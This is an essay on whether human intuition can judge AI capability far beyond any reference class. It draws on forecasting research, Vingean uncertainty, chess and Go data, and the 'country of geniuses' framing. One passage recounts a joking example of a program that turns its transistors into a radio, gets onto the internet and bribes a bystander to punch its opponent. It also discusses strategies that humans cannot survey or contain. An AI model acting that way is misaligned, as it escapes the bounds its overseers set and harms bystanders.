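# Whether human intuition can assess capability levels beyond any existing reference class

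## What it means to judge a capability nobody has met

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on estimating what a system could do if it were much more capable than any person or machine so far. People rarely have to make such estimates elsewhere. How much could a system far better at research than any living scientist get done in a year? Someone who pictures Einstein with a fast computer might answer "a few great papers", while someone who pictures a thousand laboratories might answer "a century of medical progress". Neither has met such a system, so each bases the answer on something more familiar.

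A precise definition of the system helps less than one might hope. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would need perhaps a tenth of that time, or less, so a year of its work is worth at least some hundreds of thousands of expert-years. But that figure measures only effort, and doesn't tell people what they wanted to know, which is how many cures or theorems the effort would produce.

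### Capability and intuition

Capability here means what a system can reliably get done, as distinct from how it works or what it wants. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how language models learn to reason, counts a task as feasible for a model only if the chance of success stays above a set margin, which rules out lucky guesses. Researchers estimate that chance by running the model many times. Even if the model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. People therefore have to infer capability from trials even when anyone can run the system, and they have no trials to infer it from when nobody has built the system.

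Where there are no trials, people fall back on intuition, which is judgment made without explicit calculation and drawn from experience of similar cases. Psychologists have a fairly settled account of when it works. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were mostly right. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how they came to agree. Both accepted the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess master sees a good move at once because the position resembles some of the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns stored over years of play.

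If intuition is recognition, it requires cues that correlate with outcomes and a chance to learn them. A neonatal nurse has both, because infants who are falling ill show early signs and the nurse has seen many of them. A stock trader lacks valid cues, because any public sign that predicted a share's performance would already have moved its price. A fire crew in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged has had no chance to learn the relevant cues, however many ordinary fires it has fought.

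The person guessing at the research system is in the fire crew's position. What far more capable minds achieve may well follow regularities, but nobody has watched enough of these minds to learn them. Feeling confident doesn't help either, since, as Kahneman and Klein stress, sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. People are also worse at allowing for their ignorance when they know less. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency, reviewed studies that asked people for ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside the range about 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. In one comparison, the rate was 15 percent for the distance from London to Tel Aviv and 28 percent for the similar distance from New Delhi to Peking, which respondents knew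 less about.

### Forecasting from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to rely less on the details of a case and more on how similar cases turned out. A publisher estimating a new novel's sales knows something about its author, style and plot, and also knows, or can find out, how novels of that type have sold. Those earlier novels are a reference class, a set of past cases considered similar enough to the present one to base an estimate on. Taking the outside view means estimating from the outcomes of those cases, while taking the inside view means estimating from the details and causes of the case itself.

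Most people take the inside view by default, and it makes plans look safer than they are. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner discounts it. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent.

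Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had fared. The expert recalled, with some discomfort, that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team continued anyway. The curriculum took eight years to finish, and schools rarely used it.

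In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells that story and describes how he turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, then lays out how those projects ended and finds the new project's place in that spread. For British roads, the class held 172 projects. Half overran their budgets by no more than about 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. So planners with a £100 million estimate for a motorway should budget £115 million if they can accept an even chance of overrunning, and £132 million if they want a one-in-five chance. Planners don't have to imagine a strike or a flood, because the figures already include the effects of past ones. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method for large projects in 2004.

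The original version leaves more room for intuition, and its arithmetic shows exactly where the past cases enter. An editor's hunch is that a book will sell 12,000 copies. Books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor expects to be right 80 percent of the time when guessing which of two manuscripts will sell more, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into an accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast moves from the average towards the hunch by that fraction:

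4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The forecast would drop to 4,000 if accuracy were zero, however much the editor loved the book, and leaving it at 12,000 would be justified only if accuracy were perfect.

The same calculation can't be completed for the research system. Anyone can supply a hunch, but there is no average to compare it with, because no one has a list of what such systems achieved in their first year. There is also no accuracy score, because nobody has made a series of guesses about such systems and checked them. The method needs past cases with known outcomes and a reason to think the new case is like them. In the curriculum story, when a colleague asked the expert whether the team was like the earlier ones, the expert could think of nothing that set it favourably apart. A system that is by definition better than everything on record is certain to differ from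 past cases in a relevant way.

Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, recognized that some forecasting problems are "essentially unique". Their examples in 1977 were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They also offered a partial solution, which was to estimate a different quantity. You can learn little about the cost of developing one product from the cost of developing an unrelated one, but the percentages by which the two projects exceeded their budgets may be comparable. Similarly, one might ask how much faster discovery went in the past when research effort multiplied, instead of asking what the research system would discover. There is historical evidence on that question, but it varies by field and century and may not agree, which is a small instance of what statisticians call the reference class problem.

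Another objection is that a method built on past cases will almost never predict something outside their range. Flyvbjerg concedes this for unprecedented outcomes, and also concedes that the right class is harder to choose when the technology is new. Kahneman and Tversky answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. That seems to me a good reason for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts not to try to pick out the rare bestsellers. It is a weaker reason when there is only one case, everyone already agrees it would be exceptional, and the dispute is over how exceptional.

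### Superintelligence and its three forms

A system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks is usually called a superintelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, used the best human brains as the threshold. Genewein and colleagues use a higher one, large groups of experts, and exclude programs such as the Go player AlphaGo, which beat people in only one domain. They also note that current models already surpass people in many respects, so people have some experience of capabilities above human level, but nobody has seen a system that is far above that level at nearly everything.

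Such a system could be "super" in different ways, which matters when estimating what it would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only faster. A chemist who thought ten times as fast would get through a year's thinking in about five weeks.
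- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller minds, and is strongest where a job splits into parts. Ten thousand chemists can divide ten thousand compounds among themselves and check them all in the time it takes to check one.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The comparison is with other animals: a chimpanzee with more time, or with more chimpanzees to help, still does not prove a theorem about prime numbers.

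Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* points out that one person working at ten times the normal pace finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Still, both advantages exist in mild form among humans. Some people work faster than others and some teams are larger, so there is at least a record to start from. Quality is harder to judge because nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the qualitative advantages of machines, though harder to predict than raw speed, might matter more.

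### Four judgments that people run together

Someone who answers the question "How capable would it be?" may be making any of four judgments: which of two systems is stronger (*rank*), by how much (*distance*), what the stronger one would achieve (*outcome*), and what steps it would take to get there (*method*).

A chess beginner playing a grandmaster can tell that the grandmaster is stronger and will win, but not how. The beginner can look for the best move on the board, but will find only the best move that a beginner can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, says his own chess is far too weak to tell the two apart, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it implies a prediction about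 who will win when they play each other.

The beginner misjudges how much stronger an opponent is without noticing. Suppose one opponent would beat the beginner in 99 games out of 100 and another in 9,999 out of 10,000. The weaker opponent has about a 90 percent chance of winning ten games in a row, and the stronger has a 99.9 percent chance. Ten straight losses are therefore almost no help in telling which opponent the beginner is playing. The beginner can learn the difference only from other people, since players of every strength in between have played one another and their results are available. When an opponent is stronger than every human, there are no human players between that opponent and the strongest human to provide such results.

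It is possible to predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of its steps. Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, provided that the friend wants to get you there, plans competently and knows the roads. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of the moves but confident of success.

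This confidence depends on knowing the goal and knowing that it can be reached, as we do with chess and airport runs. In a year of open-ended research, we may know neither. Whether the system could halt ageing depends on how ageing works as well as on what the system can do, and Genewein and colleagues state that even AI far beyond human level would not be certain to manage it. A beginner's easy forecast that a grandmaster will win may therefore be a good model for forecasting who would win a contest, but it is a poor one for forecasting discoveries.

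Judging method is complicated by the fact that following a step is easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein note that Kasparov saw patterns other grandmasters could not see unaided, but that those grandmasters could recognise he was right once someone led them through the idea. A person who cannot predict how a stronger mind will proceed may still be able to check some of its work afterwards. Whether intuition deserves trust may therefore depend on which of the four judgments is being made, and people who seem to disagree about superintelligence are sometimes making different ones.

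The field is divided among four views. The first is that human intuition developed around human beings and fails beyond the range of human ability. The second is that groups of elite thinkers, such as a very large number of Nobel laureates working very fast, are similar enough to a capability beyond human experience that we can use them to judge it. The third is that the record of past technologies and forecasts is a better guide than imagination. The fourth is that intelligence does not fall on a single scale, and that the limits on what any mind can achieve may be not far above the best that people already do.

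## The view that human intuition stops at the human range

People learn to judge minds by dealing with other people. Those who hold the first view think this training helps only up to about the level of the cleverest person anyone has met, and that beyond that people are guessing, even if it feels like judgment. The idea goes back to a science-fiction writer who could not get a story to work.

### The story Vinge could not write

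Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and fiction writer, published an early story called "Bookworm, Run!" about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified. He thought the important story would have been the sequel, about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalls this in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and the passage opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI safety.

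Vinge extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and reached a point where he could not go on. He came to think that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own has this problem, and that history would reach such a point too, a singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the creation of such minds was imminent, and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the effect first, because they had to invent specific events and kept running into what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

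Campbell claimed that an author cannot write down the reasoning of a better thinker, while Vinge claimed that nobody can foresee what the world would be like once such thinkers exist. Vinge's claim does not follow from Campbell's, since a passenger who can't predict a driver's turns can still predict that the car will reach the airport. Campbell's claim also has exceptions. An author can spend a month on a plan that a character makes in a minute, which gives readers a passable portrayal of a speed superintelligence. This does not work for a mind of higher quality, which would have ideas that the author would not reach in any number of months.

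### From village idiot to Einstein

Campbell's letter leaves open how much lies beyond the author's reach. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate it. He explains why with two drawings in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, as a line with "village idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right, with the two humans side by side.

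Everyone we deal with falls between the village idiot and Einstein in intelligence. We get plenty of practice at telling people apart within that range and none outside it, so we come to treat it as the whole scale. Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that the range is short. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart, much as a chess beginner who loses every game to two opponents of very different strength cannot tell which is better.

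At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the second drawing and objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, because he pictured a planet-sized computer on the right. His colleague Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics who discussed enhanced humans seemed to space the mouse, average human, college professor and "transhuman" evenly, and then put Einstein beyond the transhuman.

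Yudkowsky expects a lot of room above Einstein because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, not for research. A brain that needs all its concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers is a poor tool for physics. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month, and no human comes near that. The calculation leaves out anything an insight may have to wait for, such as an experiment or another person's result. It gives a reason to think Einstein was far from the limit, but no estimate of what a better mind would achieve.

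Yudkowsky says his own sense of scale came from reading about planet-sized brains at the age of twelve, and he admits that drawing conclusions from them commits the fallacy of generalising from fiction. He writes that when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, you hear "only your own mind talking". The view therefore applies to the people who hold it. They can argue that the scale of intelligence extends past humans, but their pictures of minds beyond that point are no better founded than Hofstadter's.

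### Predicting the win without the moves

The argument that people cannot foresee a stronger player's moves doesn't depend on either drawing. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could predict its move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and do exactly as well as Deep Blue. So if you don't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. Its programmers also had to give up knowing what it would play in order to build something that played better than they did.

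Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, limits the proof to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that people may do better than chance. A weak chess player can often predict a grandmaster's next move, for instance when there is only one legal way out of check, and still lose the game.

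Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also requires that the domain be too complicated for perfect play and that the person predicting work without a machine. One reader objected that anybody could predict every move by carrying out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second, day and night, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The objection does show that Deep Blue's advantage over a person working on paper was speed. A system can therefore be unpredictable in practice even if people could, in principle, do everything it does.

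The programmers knew that the program chose its moves to win. As they made it stronger, they became less sure of its next move but more sure that it would win. This is called Vingean uncertainty.

### RandomBlue

Suppose you have no idea which of the 20 legal opening moves Deep Blue will choose in a chess game, so you give each a probability of 5 percent. Contributors to Arbital point out that these probabilities are certain to be well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will be played. They then imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. At every turn you hold the same belief about both players' next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

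A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Let every position have 20 moves, only one of them good, and suppose that you can't tell which. Deep Blue always finds the good move, and RandomBlue finds it one time in 20. You still give every move 5 percent in both cases, because the good move could be any of them. But after five turns Deep Blue has made five good moves, while the chance that RandomBlue has done so is

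(1/20)<sup>5</sup> = 1 in 3,200,000.

The probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves reflect only where a piece may go, but the result depends on how good the moves are. Someone who could work out every line of play to its end would know which move was good, and would no longer assign every possible move the same probability.

A surprising move also means something different from each player. Suppose you know some chess and think a quiet move would give your opponent a 70 percent chance of winning and a queen sacrifice only 20 percent, so you consider the sacrifice very unlikely. Deep Blue then sacrifices its queen. The program makes a move only if its search scores that move above every alternative. You may have overrated the quiet move, but the sacrifice had to outscore all the other moves as well, so it is probably much better than you thought. Your 20 percent estimate should rise,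 most likely to above 70. If RandomBlue makes the same sacrifice, its random draw has produced an unlikely move. Your estimate stays at 20 percent, and you can expect an easier game than before.

Yudkowsky had used an earlier version of the example, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, in his 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*, and readers pointed out some of the example's limits. One noted that an opponent who moves completely at random will also surprise you, and that each surprise will make you more confident of winning. A surprising move is therefore a sign of strength only if you already have reason to think the opponent is strong. Another asked what would happen if Kasparov himself supplied the probabilities for the randomised player. That player would be very strong, and if Kasparov could play perfectly, the two would be equal. So how much worse the randomised player is than the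 original depends on how well the person supplying the probabilities understands the game.

People had reason to think Deep Blue was strong because it had a record of results. The research system from the previous section has no such record, and people call it strong only because they defined it as strong.

### What stays predictable

This view still allows people some knowledge of more capable minds. Contributors to Arbital reject the idea that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". They imagine finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Metal pipes would suggest that its builders needed something that keeps its shape, and superconducting cables would suggest that they needed to move electricity without waste. An engineer could recognise the machine as the work of very able designers without knowing what it was for.

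Yampolskiy collects several replies to Vinge in the same spirit. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, that competing agents would behave in some respects as economic theory predicts, and that much else would follow from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics at least let us rule out some possibilities. For example, no chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

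These predictions come from physics, economics and engineering, so they could all be correct even if nobody has any useful intuition about minds beyond the human range. They are also loose, because physical law allows a great deal that people have never done. Both "a few great papers" and "a century of medical progress" fall well within its limits.

### Strategies nobody would think of

People could list Deep Blue's legal moves, but outside a board game they may not be able to list an agent's options at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot survey all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and uses them in ways people would not recognise as successful if they saw the plan in advance.

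The wiki's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over the walls but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because seeing why it works requires knowing that a compressed gas gives off heat and that it cools when it expands. The grandmasters could follow Kasparov's idea once someone had led them through it, but going through the sketch would not help this person without the physics. Switching the machine on would show that it works, but a person judging a future system has at most a sketch.

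However, an AI system can surprise people without being more capable than they are. It may search a part of the strategy space that people handle badly and still be less competent overall. Contributors to Arbital think most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way.

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is historical. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and there is no obvious reason to think the present generation is the first to know all the facts that matter. This is an outside-view argument with past centuries as the reference class, so anyone who uses it has to grant that past cases can be evidence about unprecedented ones. Because the new methods came from accumulated knowledge and not from better brains, the argument gives more direct support to the claim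 that people will be surprised than to the claim that better brains will surprise them.

The argument fails for noughts and crosses. An adult who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so even the best possible opponent can only draw. Predicting a perfect player's moves, up to ties between equally good ones, requires being able to play as well as that player, which this adult can do. This is possible only in very small games. A computer solved draughts in 2007, so perfect play is known, but no person can memorise the solution.

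Even the small game is safe only while the contest stays on the board, because every game and every computer is part of a larger world in which nobody can list all the moves. The wiki gives the joking example of a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Evidence could partly settle whether people misjudge distance as badly as Yudkowsky's drawing implies, but the drawing has no units. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts distinguishes three quantities the drawing could show: differences between brains, differences in performance, and the effort needed to build a machine that performs at each level. The village idiot and Einstein may be close together on one of these and far apart on another.

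Human brains are certainly similar, but human performance can vary widely. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But the ratio between best and worst depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with an absolute scale, such as running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good.

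People with similar brains can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the best run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. We also can't infer much from the similarity of brains about the effort of building a machine. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the brain-dead person's level needs only a little more work to reach the healthy person's.

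The effort needed to build a system is the easiest of the three to check, because engineers have improved programs for several games from beginner level to beyond the best human players.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

| Game | Early level reached | Top human level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
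| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | 1994 | About 40 |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings. These are computed from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest recorded human rating is 2,882. The first complete chess program, written around 1957, already played at roughly 800. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing of the human range to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, stood at 2,851. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win as the end date because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

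Programs therefore gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best had reached 3,558, a gain of another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. Progress seems to have continued at much the same speed after programs passed the top of the human range. The human range, from 800 to 2,882, covers about three quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best program of 2020. On this measure, Hofstadter was closer to the truth about chess than Yudkowsky. However, the early ratings are uncertain. The group took the 1957 figure from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find his source for it.

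Grace (2020) had even less data for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. She relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. To date when they passed the best humans, she used two results from 2017. In May, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so it was almost certainly better than Ke even if the May version was not reliably better.

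Computers took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, as *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) noted, and the clear cases of a faster crossing were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. But this pattern may not extend to all of intelligence. Most of the well-documented cases are board games. A reader of psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, pointed out that people stage contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so the contests on record are the ones where the machine stayed near human level for a while. A comment under AI Impacts' copy of Grace's article suggested that the best chess players may have trained much more than the rest, in which case a wide range of chess skill is compatible with a narrow range of general intelligence.

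Grace herself gave a numerical reason why a more general AI might cross the human range faster. Doubling the hardware gave chess programs only 30 to 60 extra Elo points, but she roughly estimated that doubling a person's brain size would do more. Brain size varies by about 10 percent from person to person, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Because the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, that corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which might be worth 300 Elo points.

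Seven doublings would cover the whole human range in chess if each added 300 points, but it would take between 35 and 70 if each added 30 to 60. Each step of the estimate is weak, as Grace says, and no human brain is anywhere near twice the normal size. The estimate still shows how crossing the same range could take decades with one kind of algorithm and a few years with another.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the evidence

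Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. As he explained it, an AI might reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Go had seemed to him to support this. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Then he saw Grace's longer records, and in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he tried four ways of reconciling them with Yudkowsky's argument.

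Grace attributed the wide variation in human ability to harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones, and some make brains work worse. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, however hard the machine was to design, so people would differ widely in ability even if improving on the best of them were extremely difficult. Alexander thought this explained why people vary but didn't resolve the main puzzle, because it still seemed to him that the distance from a mouse to an average person was immensely greater than the distance from that person to Einstein.

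Perhaps, then, human brains are powerful but poorly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. People who are bad at chess may be using their brains as inefficiently as she uses her computer, while masters have found how to use more of the brain's power. If so, driving should be different, because brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them. Yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to him stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

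Alexander also considered that "human level" might be an average. A driving program could have superhuman reflexes but be hopeless on ice, which would put it somewhere in the middle overall. He believed this explanation was true but incomplete, because he found it surprising that such averages fall inside the human range so often.

That left the possibility that the human range really is enormous. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project progresses steadily and takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's score, it will take another 45 to reach Einstein's, and most of those years will fall within the human range. He cited brain volumes as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, these ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of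 these brains and a large chimpanzee brain of 500.

Such comparisons depend on whether the steps are measured by ratio or by subtraction. Alexander looked at encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). The data don't determine which method to use. Anyone who judges the distance to a superintelligence intuitively has also chosen between them, probably without noticing.

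Alexander settled on the explanation that the human range of intelligence is enormous, mainly because he could think of nothing better, and it didn't reassure him much. AI progressing at a steady pace would take a long time to cross such a range. But evolution would have produced that range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

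### Language models in the human range

Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point. In 2025 he wrote on X that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that it was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. When readers asked what he was retracting, he said it was his view of how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. He had not changed his mind about how much lies above Einstein.

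Results in mathematics now allow a rough check on the five years. In July 2025, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

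If a proof of that hypothesis counts as Einstein's level, the passage in mathematics took about two and a half years counting from GPT-4o, or a little under four counting from GPT-4 in 2023. This is much faster than in chess or Go, but much slower than overnight. Mathematics is only one subject, however, and a model and a professional mathematician produced the proof together.

Progress below the human range fits Yudkowsky's drawing less well. If GPT-2, from 2019, was at the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4 was slightly above the village idiot's, then the long gap between those levels took four years to cross, and the tiny gap within the human range took nearly as long. With Yudkowsky's own later date for the village idiot, the long gap took more than five years and the tiny one about two and a half. Either way, the human gap looks shorter than the gap below it but not tiny, although placing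 a language model level with an animal is guesswork.

Language models may also be an unfair test, because they begin by learning to predict human writing. Ordinary people have written far more of it than geniuses have, so a model trained this way could reach ordinary ability quickly and then slow down, even if ordinary and genius-level ability were close together on a more fundamental scale. Models' progress in mathematics since 2024 doesn't look like a slowdown, but that may be because they were trained after that first stage on problems with checkable answers.

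Yudkowsky's error is some evidence about intuition. By 2008 he had been thinking about minds beyond the human range since his teens, and he distrusted his own pictures of them. He still misjudged the time needed to cross a stretch entirely within the human range, where people have the most experience. People had learned to tell one another apart, but nobody had learned from this how long it takes to get a machine from one person's level to another's. Above Einstein, people lack even the experience of telling minds apart, which is equally a reason to doubt anyone who feels sure that the stretch is short or that it is long.

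## The view that groups of elite thinkers can serve as the measure

People who hold the second view can accept that nobody can picture a mind far above Einstein's. They start from familiar minds, such as those of Nobel laureates, and ask what a great many of them could do if they worked very fast. Genewein and colleagues did this when they measured a superintelligence against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts.

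### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this view its best-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine such a country appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else.

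The phrase sums up a longer definition from an earlier essay. Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. He adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or slower software to respond.

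Using a group of elite thinkers as the measure replaces one unimaginable mind with three familiar quantities: how many minds there are, how fast they work and how good each one is. Anyone can multiply the first two to get the total amount of thinking. For example, fifty million minds working at ten times normal speed do 500 million years of thinking in a year.

The comparison is most convincing as a lower bound. If a company can run 50 million copies of a system, and each copy can do whatever a laureate can, then together they can do at least what 50 million laureates could. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing what a better mind would think of. Vinge could have written about a very large, busy laboratory, even though Campbell was right that he could not write the thoughts of an amplified human.

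Amodei mostly uses the comparison in this way. He asks what a national security adviser should tell a head of state about the new country, and thinks the adviser would probably call it the most serious threat in a century. The adviser can make that judgment without predicting any inventions. Amodei calls the analogy imperfect, but his reason is that the geniuses might have very strange motives, not that they might have ideas beyond any laureate's.

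Even as a lower bound, a country of 50 million Nobel laureates is less familiar than it seems. Fewer than a thousand people have ever won a Nobel Prize in a science, and they never all worked together on one project. People know roughly what a laureate is like and how many 50 million is, but they have never seen 50 million laureates. By Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition, a feeling about what such a country could do must come from multiplying one laureate's contribution by 50 million rather than from recognition, so it is only as good as the assumption that the contributions add up.

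### Counting AI in human researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base a forecast on this comparison. They measure "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On early 2025 trends, the effort available from AI was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grew 2.5-fold.

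Suppose AI begins with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, as in one example, and the world has about ten million human researchers. At 25-fold annual growth, AI would catch up in about 17 months. If all the inhabitants of Amodei's country did research, they would already do 50 times as much thinking as the world's human researchers.

They then ask how much further research effort would grow in the ten years after AI drew level with people.

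| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4 percent | About 1.5-fold |
| AI, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the other trends are slower than today's. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the decade would bring more technological progress than three hundred years at the present pace. A century's worth would require only a 600-fold increase in effort, which means nearly doubling it each year.

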